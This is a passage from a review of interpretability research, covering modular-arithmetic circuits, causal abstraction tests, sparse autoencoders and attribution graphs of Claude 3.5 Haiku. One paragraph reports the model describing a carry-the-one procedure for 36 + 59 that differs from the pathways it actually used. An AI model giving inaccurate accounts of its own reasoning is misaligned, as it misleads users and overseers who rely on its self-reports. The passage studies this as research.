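McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a looser scheme based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On a clock with 91 positions, a hidden unit whose activation repeats every seven numbers can indicate the first remainder, since it responds equally to 3, 10, 17 and so on. On a clock with a prime number of positions, such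 as 113, no such exact groups exist, but a unit whose activation follows a wave can still respond strongly to some numbers and weakly to others. Each set of units then narrows the answer to a band of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets support.

McCracken and colleagues proved that a few waves are enough. For n positions and m waves with randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

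m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four waves are enough for 113 positions and eight for 11,300. In trained clocks, pizzas and plain layered networks, the number of waves grew with the logarithm of n, as predicted. The researchers also replaced hidden units with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the deeper layers of transformers, they had to add terms for waves in the sum a + b.

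They called their scheme an "abstract algorithm" and compared it to a search procedure that programmers can write in different ways, but an appendix placed it at Marr's computational level instead of the algorithmic one. The uncertainty is understandable, because a description that covers more networks has to leave out more detail. "Adds modulo 113" describes every successful network but doesn't predict how any of them computes the answer. The remainder scheme predicts how many waves to look for, but its formula for the output leaves out the term for the distance between the two numbers, and the clock and pizza algorithms differ in that term.

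Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm. They grouped the units that share a representation, studied the shape each group's activations form, and found equivalent shapes across hundreds of circuits. This is good evidence that the two kinds of network store numbers in the same way, but the difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured remains. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much of the output one expects an algorithm to predict.

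Circles also appear outside transformers trained on number symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication multiply by adding exponents. Modular multiplication had looked like an exception because the networks' activations seemed to contain waves of every frequency, and earlier researchers had found no simple algorithm in them. According to the paper, they had been using the wrong coordinates. On a clock with seven positions, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except zero has an exponent. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. Ordinary multiplication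 gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's activations reduce to a few waves.

The network was the same in both analyses. In 1986, Smolensky had shown that the choice of patterns determines how simple the laws about them look. The multiplication example also shows that failing to find a simple higher-level description is weak evidence that none exists.

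### Symbols in the problem or in the mechanism

The traditional argument that people think in symbols is based on their ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endless new sentences and learn from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that these abilities no longer show that people think in symbols, because modern networks without built-in symbols can behave as if they followed symbolic rules and do much of the same. For example, about 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

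Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols an important role. The networks acquired these abilities from data such as language, computer code and mathematics, which symbolic systems had generated. A grammar or a logic may therefore correctly describe the problem that a network or a person has to solve, while the mechanism only approximates the solution. The mechanism can then explain errors such as the tendency of both people and language models to judge an argument's logic partly by how believable its conclusion is.

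Modular addition fits this picture fairly well. The rule for addition states the problem exactly, and the network solves it using waves and angles that are not part of the rule. The SCAN network fits less well, because a symbolic description applies to its internal encoding too. Griffiths and colleagues allow for such cases. They claim only that arguing for symbols in the mechanism now requires better evidence than behaviour, such as showing that networks produce the behaviour by implementing a symbolic system.

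The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini does put them in the mechanism, at least for some human thought. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, a manuscript that has circulated since early 2025, he separates two versions of the language of thought hypothesis. In the classical version, which Fodor defended, the representations are digital, like the strings of symbols in a computer. Piccinini argues that neuroscience has ruled this out. In the nonclassical version, which he accepts, some brain states have parts that work like subjects and predicates and combine into something like sentences, but the brain encodes and processes them nondigitally. Aydede raised this kind of possibility in 1997. Piccinini expects the nonclassical version to cover only a limited range of thought, close to inner speech, and he doesn't offer a detailed model.

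Piccinini reaches this view by a different route from Griffiths and colleagues, who compare what people and artificial networks can do and want researchers to look inside the networks. He starts from the brain, restoring the level that Marr and Poggio called "mechanisms" and renaming it "architecture". He argues that architecture limits which algorithms can run, so evidence about neurons bears on which algorithms the mind uses. The clock and pizza algorithms illustrate this on a small scale, since reducing attention changed the procedure that networks learned for the same sums.

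Both sides doubt that the brain manipulates symbols as a digital computer does, though Piccinini is more certain. Griffiths and colleagues think symbols may be needed only to state the problem, whereas Piccinini thinks some neural representations are language-like. The SCAN network shows that something like his middle position is possible, because its activations are continuous but have parts with roles that the decoder uses. However, its commands are far simpler than thoughts with subjects and predicates, and an artificial network can't confirm his claim about brains.

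## 2021–2026: Causal abstraction as a test of higher-level explanations

When Soulos and colleagues replaced "opposite" with "around" inside their network's activations, the output changed as a symbolic description predicted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) developed experiments of this kind into a general test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, then proposes which activations hold each of its intermediate results. Finally, the researcher changes those activations and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

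### Swapping an intermediate result

Geiger and colleagues used the example of a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. One possible algorithm adds a and b, stores the result and then adds c. Given (1, 2, 3), it stores 3 and returns 6. Given (4, 5, 6), it stores 9 and returns 15. If someone replaces the stored 3 with 9 during the run on (1, 2, 3), the algorithm adds c, which is 3, to 9 and returns 12.

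The researcher then does the same thing to the network. They run it on (4, 5, 6), record the activations that supposedly hold a + b, insert them into the run on (1, 2, 3) and let the rest of the network compute as usual. This is called an interchange intervention. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one trial.

One trial is weak evidence because a different algorithm can produce the same output. If the network instead added b and c first, and the recorded activations held that sum, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Taking the activations from (4, 5, 9) would distinguish the two algorithms, because adding a and b first would give 9 + 3 = 12, while adding b and c first would give 1 + 14 = 15. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs, and the hypothesis is fully correct only if the network gives the predicted output for every pair.

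### Alignment maps

A network can spread a value such as a + b across several units. Suppose one unit holds (a + b) + c, another holds (a + b) − c, and the network outputs the value of the first. Neither unit alone holds a + b, but half the sum of their activations equals a + b, and half their difference equals c.

| | First unit (output) | Second unit | a + b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
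| Run on (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| First run after the swap | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

To make the swap, the researcher converts the activations into the values in the last two columns, replaces 3 with 9, and converts back. The output is 12, as predicted. Copying the first unit's activation directly from one run to the other would have given 15.

The alignment map is the rule that converts activations into these new coordinates. It must be reversible so that the researcher can change one coordinate and convert the result back into a full set of activations. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network under a given alignment map if every intervention on the network's coordinates has the same effect as the matching change to the algorithm's variables.

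### What interventions add

Smolensky's strict notion of implementation required φ(F(x)) = G(φ(x)), where F is the network's update, φ maps a network state to its meaning and G is the higher-level law. A network can satisfy this equation in every state it reaches without intervention, even if it never uses an intermediate result that G uses. For example, a network might compute a + b + c directly from its inputs and also have a unit that holds a + b but has no connection to the output. Without intervention, the output equals the unit's value plus c. But if a + b = 3 and c = 3, changing the unit to 9 leaves the output at 6, whereas the higher-level law predicts 12.

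Causal abstraction rules out this network by requiring

φ(F(I(x))) = G(J(φ(x)))

where I changes the network's activations and J makes the matching change to the algorithm's variables. If neither changes anything, this is the older equation. Researchers usually restrict I to values that the network produces for some other input, so they don't test what would happen if a + b were, say, 400.

The idle unit would also mislead a researcher using a probe, which is a classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues compared probes with interchange interventions on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Probes could predict the relation between the sentences' object phrases from nearly all the locations tested, but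 interchange interventions found only a few where that relation affected the answer in the predicted way.

### Grading an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely pass every trial, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tried

A score of 1 means that the algorithm's predictions held every time. A lower score shows how often they held but not under what conditions, which Smolensky's refinement would also require.

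Another way to grade the match is to look for a set of inputs within which every swap works. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), which introduced the interchange intervention, found four such sets in BERT, containing 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Within each set, BERT behaved exactly like an algorithm that stores the relation between two words. This method comes closer to refinement because it identifies cases where the algorithm matches exactly. But a list of examples doesn't show what they have in common, so it helps little in predicting whether the algorithm will fit a new one.

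*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general account of the theory, connects it with the earlier debate. It compares interpreting a trained network to explaining the human mind, and cites Smolensky's 1986 work on concepts distributed over many units.

### Price limits in Alpaca

Researchers can't find the alignment map for a large model by inspection, so they train one to raise the interchange intervention accuracy while keeping the model's weights fixed. They usually allow only linear maps that rotate or reflect the space of activations. The sum-and-difference map does this too, but it also changes the scale.

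In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to answer "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms as explanations of its behavior. All four always give the right answer, so comparing their answers could not distinguish them.

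Interventions can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. Suppose two questions each ask whether a price falls between two limits. The first has limits of $2.00 and $6.00 and a price of $1.00, and the second has limits of $3.00 and $8.00 and a price of $9.00. The correct answer to both is "no". One algorithm stores whether the price is above the lower limit, which is true only in the second question. If the second run's value replaces the first run's, the price passes the lower check, and since $1.00 is below $6.00, the answer becomes "yes". Another algorithm stores the midpoint of the limits and checks whether the price is close enough to it. Replacing the first question's midpoint of $4.00 with the second's, $5.50, moves it further from the price, so the answer stays "no".

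| What the algorithm stores | Answer after this swap | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | Yes | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Separate results for the lower and upper limits | Yes, if only the lower result is swapped | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the limits | No | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Both limits, as a single range | No | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

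The first two algorithms clearly fit better. Each score is the best over many positions in the text and seven of Alpaca's layers, so the scores overstate how well all four algorithms fit, but the comparison with random rotations shows how much each gained from the training. A score can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 85% because a swap sometimes puts the model into a state from which it answers more reliably.

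The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, but the rival algorithms' lower scores suggest that training cannot make it fit just any algorithm. The same may not hold for more flexible maps.

### A map that does the algorithm's work

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without some such restriction, and under the paper's assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Passing the test is then almost no evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

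For the network that adds three digits, the map might turn each run into a code of two numbers, such as (0.17, 0.58) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (0.42, 0.91) for (4, 5, 6). No two inputs share a first number or a second number, so either number alone identifies the whole input. If we assign the first number to the variable a + b, we can always read a + b from it, as we could any other function of the input.

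Swapping the first number gives (0.42, 0.58), a code that no input produces. The 0.42 identifies the input (4, 5, 6), so a + b should be 9. The 0.58 identifies (1, 2, 3), so c should be 3, and the algorithm's answer is 12. The map can convert this code back into any unused activation pattern from which the rest of the network outputs 12, so the swap succeeds whether or not the network ever computes a + b.

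A researcher can make a rival algorithm fit without changing the network by mapping the mixed codes to different patterns. The map then performs the algorithm's computation.

The proof applies this construction layer by layer and needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if it never ends. This is true of texts, which are finite strings of tokens.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information is lost. Sutter and colleagues proved that this is almost certain in a transformer with random weights.
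- From every layer, some activation pattern leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so its output already matches the algorithm's when nobody intervenes.

The first assumption ensures that the map always has unused patterns available. If the inputs can be put in a numbered list, so can all the mixed codes. But the patterns that lead to any given output, like the real numbers between 0 and 1, are too numerous to list this way. This step treats activations as infinitely precise, which they aren't on a real computer. The proof also gives no method for finding the map from a limited number of examples.

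Sutter and colleagues therefore tried training flexible maps. In one task, the model has to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm stores which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. The researchers tested versions of Pythia, a family of language models, that had random weights and had never learned any language. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy. In small networks with random weights, they exceeded 80% on a different task.

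These untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the result extends to cases the theorem doesn't cover. It shows that a model can get a perfect score even if it cannot do the task.

Another experiment is more worrying for those studying competent models, because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. Let P, Q and R be three statements, each about whether a pair of inputs matches. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate results. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first formula and another to store those of the second. They then tested both formulas on the layer trained to hold these results. With linear maps, the right formula scored perfectly, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With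 non-linear maps, the two formulas scored almost the same.

Flexible maps did not always succeed. In another task, an algorithm that copied its first input stayed near 50% on new examples. A map trained on only 1,000 examples exceeded 99% on those examples. So the map could memorise the answers for a small set, but training did not produce one that generalised to new examples.

### 45,543 explanations of a tiny network

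Simple maps can also support more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "one or the other, but not both". The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search the possible explanations systematically.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave every correct answer when the rest was removed, and found 85. They then labelled each unit in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. If everything above 0.3 counts as "true", the unit computes "or", but if the threshold is 0.7, it computes "and". The circuits had 45,543 consistent labellings in total, an average of about 536 each.

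The researchers also started from two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for the algorithms' intermediate results in the network. Both algorithms achieved perfect scores, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues counted the same algorithm placed in different units as incompatible explanations. Both labels for the unit in the example are also true, since its activation differs for zero, one and two active inputs. A circuit that works by itself isn't necessarily the part that the intact network relies on. But the perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they came from the same kind of test that researchers use on larger models.

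Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four operations. The researchers still found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

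### Restricting the map

An obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. This restriction would have given the right result for the two formulas, and it also fits the results from the random Pythia models, where linear maps did poorly. Sutter and colleagues accept the restriction if there is reason to believe that the model encodes the relevant information linearly. But the test then assumes something about how meanings relate to activations, which is part of what researchers wanted to discover. A linear test could also miss information encoded non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks encode some information this way. They found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

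Linear maps can also give a perfect score for the wrong reason. Sutter and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that an intervention can change behaviour through a normally inactive pathway. For example, suppose a network has three units and a variable is either 1 or −1. The first unit holds the variable but does not affect the output. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs. The third also holds the variable, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second.

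In ordinary runs, only the third unit contributes to the output. But a researcher can get a perfect score from the first two units alone by swapping the average of their activations between runs and leaving their difference unchanged. If the variable is 1 in the first run and −1 in the second, the swap changes the first run's activations from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, as it would if the variable had been swapped. The reverse swap also gives the expected output, and swaps between runs with equal values change nothing.

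In this example, the researcher could detect the problem by noticing that the second unit is always 0 in ordinary runs. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that an explanation of this kind can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model. That is true of the three-unit network, where the swap does control the output, but it gives little support to the claim that the explanation describes how the network normally works.

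### Testing on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on sufficiently different ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with entirely new names, the randomly initialised Pythia model no longer matched the algorithm. The trained model still matched it perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

Wu and colleagues had similar results with Alpaca. They trained a rotation on questions with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then used it unchanged on questions with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The best score was 0.94 with the original limits and 0.95 with the new ones. A rotation trained on "yes" and "no" answers still scored 0.83 when the instructions asked for "True" and "False". In a model of the same size with random weights, the best score was 0.69, hardly better than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and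 the score fell to zero in the transfer tests.

New inputs have to differ from the map's training data in relevant ways. The random Pythia model had achieved its perfect score on sentences that were not in that data but contained names that were. Testing on new inputs also failed to distinguish the two formulas about P, Q and R, since the non-linear maps matched both. Such tests are good at detecting maps that memorise, but less effective at ruling out an algorithm that solves the same task in a different way.

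### Comparing networks instead of algorithms

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an algorithm without first specifying the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them by altering parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task.

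They then compare the models' activations, measuring how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. If two models use the same algorithm, each should resemble its own altered versions no more than it resembles the other model. The researchers make two comparisons per round, one from each model's side. If s is the number of times that the altered version is closer, and n is the number of rounds, their score is

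congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In 100 rounds, there are 200 comparisons. The congruity is 1 if the altered version is closer in 100 of them and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

They checked the method on transformers that they had programmed to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Networks with different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

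Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit to complete sentences with the right name and Pythia models use a different one. Sun and Toneva found average congruities of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. If this method is reliable, someone could study Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

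Sun and Toneva consider aligning one network with one algorithm necessary but not sufficient, and comparing many realisations gives more evidence. But they still have to know which parts of a model don't matter. For the language models, they relied on circuits that others had found, although Méloux and colleagues showed that a network can have many circuits. Sun and Toneva's measure of similarity is also linear, so it keeps part of the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

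### Whether there has to be one explanation

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs or cells depending on what they want to explain, without deciding which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a description of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

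This answer works well when explanations differ in how much detail they give. "Adds three digits" and "adds the first two, then the third" can both be true of the same network. The answer is less satisfying when two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, as the algorithms for Alpaca did, because at least one of them is then wrong, whatever the researcher's purpose. Two algorithms can both earn perfect scores when they are aligned with different activations. In that case the interventions tried so far have not produced a conflict, and researchers can either accept both algorithms or design an intervention for which their predictions differ.

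Other researchers propose requiring more evidence before accepting an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. This requirement would count against the explanation of the three-unit network because it ignores the unit that normally determines the output.

Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the change in output also reflects that compensation. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where the effects of an intervention should appear and which quantities should stay the same. In the network that adds three digits, replacing a + b should change the total but not the activations for c. They also recommend checking whether an explanation still holds when the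 task, training run or model size changes.

### What a passed test supports

According to Wu and colleagues, a perfect score would establish that an algorithm correctly describes causal structure in the model, though it might not rule out other correct descriptions. Researchers should also state which inputs and which kind of alignment map the test covered. Under those conditions, a high score supports predictions such as "if these activations had been the ones from the other question, Alpaca would have answered yes". Neither a probe nor a record of Alpaca's answers can support such a prediction.

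A high score does not establish implementation in Smolensky's sense, because the sampled swaps might all succeed while an untested one fails. A low score is also inconclusive, since the model may encode the variables in a way the map cannot capture, or use an algorithm that nobody tested.

The algorithm that checks both limits also cannot explain Alpaca's mistakes, because it always answers correctly, while Alpaca was wrong in 15% of cases. The algorithm's best score was 0.88 on questions that Alpaca had answered correctly and 0.71 on 1,000 questions that Alpaca had got wrong. The lower score is still well above the score for a random rotation, and the locations with high scores were largely the same, so Alpaca may well check the limits even when it answers wrongly. Wu and colleagues suggest building the model's errors into the algorithm, which would require finding out what else in the activations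 causes them.

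## 2022–2026: What semantic explanations of language models leave out

To test for causal abstraction, a researcher first has to write down an algorithm. This is easy for a task like checking a price against two limits, but nobody knows in advance which intermediate results to look for when a language model writes a poem or refuses a request. Researchers have tried to find them by training a second network to split the model's activations into parts that people can label. These parts never add up exactly to the original activations, and the difference is one measure of what a semantic description leaves out.

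### More features than units

A typical unit in a language model responds to several unrelated things, which makes units hard to label even though they are the obvious parts to label. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call such units polysemantic in *Unboxing the Black Box*.

The leading explanation is superposition, developed by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. A model has more features (directions that carry a meaning) than units, so features must share units. For example, two units can hold three features if "rabbit" is the pattern (1, 0), "French" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "tax law" is (−0.6, −0.8). An activation of −0.6 on the first unit could come from "French" or "tax law", so the unit has no single meaning. To read a feature, one multiplies the activations by the matching numbers in its pattern and adds the results.

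| Active features | Activations | Reading for "rabbit" | Reading for "French" | Reading for "tax law" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "French" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
| "Rabbit" and "French" | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.88 |
| All three | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If later units treat negative readings as zero, a single active feature comes through perfectly. Two active at once weaken each other, and three nearly cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language because most features, such as one for tax law, are irrelevant to most sentences. A model with thousands of units also has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions that barely interfere with each other.

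Hinton and colleagues valued the overlap between "chimpanzee" and "gorilla" because what a network learns about one carries over to the other. The overlap between "French" and "tax law" has no such benefit and arises only because the network stores more features than it has units.

### Rewriting a pattern as a sum

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find these directions. The autoencoder's stock of directions is called a dictionary, and whatever its sum of a few directions leaves over is the error:

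x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + ε

Here x is the activation pattern, each d is a feature's direction, each a is that feature's strength (zero for nearly all features), and ε is the error.

Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions above and the activations are (−1.1, 1.8). The readings are −1.1 for "rabbit", 2.1 for "French" and −0.78 for "tax law". If the autoencoder subtracts 0.1 from each reading and sets negative results to zero, only "French" is left, with a strength of 2:

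(−1.1, 1.8) = 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.2)

The last pair of numbers is the error. Its squared length is 0.05, about 1% of the pattern's 4.45, but an error this small can still change whether a later unit switches on. For example, a unit that switches on when the second activation exceeds 1.7 would do so for the original pattern but not for the reconstruction, (−1.2, 1.6).

The autoencoder is trained to keep its reconstruction error small while using few features. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that neither aim requires the features to mean anything to a person. People or other models label each feature afterwards by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. A label can fit all those texts and still describe something that only tends to accompany what the feature responds to.

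An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point but doesn't show how one state leads to the next. A transcoder takes the input to a layer of hidden units and predicts the layer's output, using sparse features in between, so it replaces the layer's arithmetic as well as its activations.

### The replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to rebuild most of a language model out of features. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and studied two of its models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. In their version, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

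ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the hidden units in layer ℓ, a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k, D(k→ℓ) is a table of weights, and the sum runs over all layers up to ℓ. The researchers replace the hidden units with these features, leave the attention operations unchanged, and call the result the replacement model.

The result resembles what Broadbent had in mind in 1985, a local network that does the job of a distributed one, but it does so only approximately. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder.

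When the 18-layer replacement ran by itself, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones where it was at least 80% confident. The mismatches arise partly because each layer of the replacement works from the slightly wrong output of earlier layers, so errors build up.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the original model's output and its reconstruction at each layer. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the researchers supplied the missing numbers. These added differences, called error nodes, affect later features, but the model doesn't show where they come from or what they mean.

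With attention held fixed, the total input to each feature is the sum of the earlier features' strengths, each multiplied by a weight, as in the ordinary update rule for units. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. They then remove the less important nodes, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

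Because the graph holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the more helpful fact that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt".

### Planning a rhyme

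In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Because the model produces one token at a time, it could instead improvise until the last word and only then find a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

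The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of "like" in the middle of the line, a word that leads up to a comparison, and raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a different line that ended in "habit". Replacing "rabbit" and "habit" with "green" had an effect only at the line break. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One printed example ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents something about the animal as well as the word.

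These results support the claim that, in the poems tested, a state at the line break influences both the last word and the words leading up to it, which can reasonably be called "planning". They don't show that the model always plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder failed to capture them or because the model had not planned.

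The changes in the model's output are the strongest evidence, because they don't depend on how closely the replacement resembles the original. Effects on other features are harder to interpret, because the method for changing features holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues also made matching changes in the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve this agreement, and may have made it slightly worse.

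The rhyme example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, the explanation covered a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Concepts, parts of concepts or products of the method

The "rabbit" in this account is a group of features that the researchers put together by hand, because single features are often narrower than the concept of interest. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features from larger dictionaries tended to cover fewer of the prompts. Broad features can also have odd gaps where narrower features take over. For example, a feature might cover American cities except New York and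 Los Angeles.

How finely the features divide "during" depends partly on how large a dictionary the researcher chose to train. Smolensky's hypothesis that the elements of a distributed network are finer than conscious concepts was about units, and a network has a fixed number of units, so the features may not support it as directly as they seem to.

Addition gives better evidence that some fine-grained features are real parts of the computation, because researchers can check them on every pair of numbers up to 99. For 36 + 59, one pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the total is near 92. Another has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and leads to an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described a different procedure, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

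The same "6 + 9" feature was active in an academic citation where the publication year could be calculated from the journal's volume number and founding date. Swapping it for a "9 + 9" feature changed the model's predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Because the feature had the expected effect in such a different setting, it is unlikely to be just a product of the method.

The arithmetic of a single layer even shows why some such intermediate step is necessary. Let u(a) be what the first number contributes to a feature's input and v(b) what the second contributes. Then

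[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If a feature's input is above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above the threshold for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The feature is therefore active for at least one sum that isn't 5, so it can't simply mean "the sum is 5". This holds for the model's own hidden units as well as for the transcoder's features, so the model needs at least one more step to identify sums of 5.

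Other steps in the graphs depend on the type of transcoder. On a prompt about Copenhagen, using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these features into features at the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but the longer one is more accurate if the original model builds up its representation of Copenhagen over several layers.

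Williams and colleagues separate two things that researchers mean by "feature". The vehicle is the direction in the activations, and the content is what that direction stands for. Researchers can identify the vehicle correctly and still be wrong about its content. Ameisen and colleagues found a "6 + 9" feature that had real effects, but they thought it meant "the sum ends in 5" until they plotted its activity on every sum.

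Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and on this view the splitting of "during" need not be a defect. Researchers can group the "during" features to predict the next word, or keep them apart to study which contexts the model distinguishes. Hu and colleagues agree that sparse features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity, but conclude that researchers should treat the choice of level as a hypothesis. For example, if a selective unit seems to explain a behaviour, they should check whether other units carry the same information without that unit.

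### The part without labels

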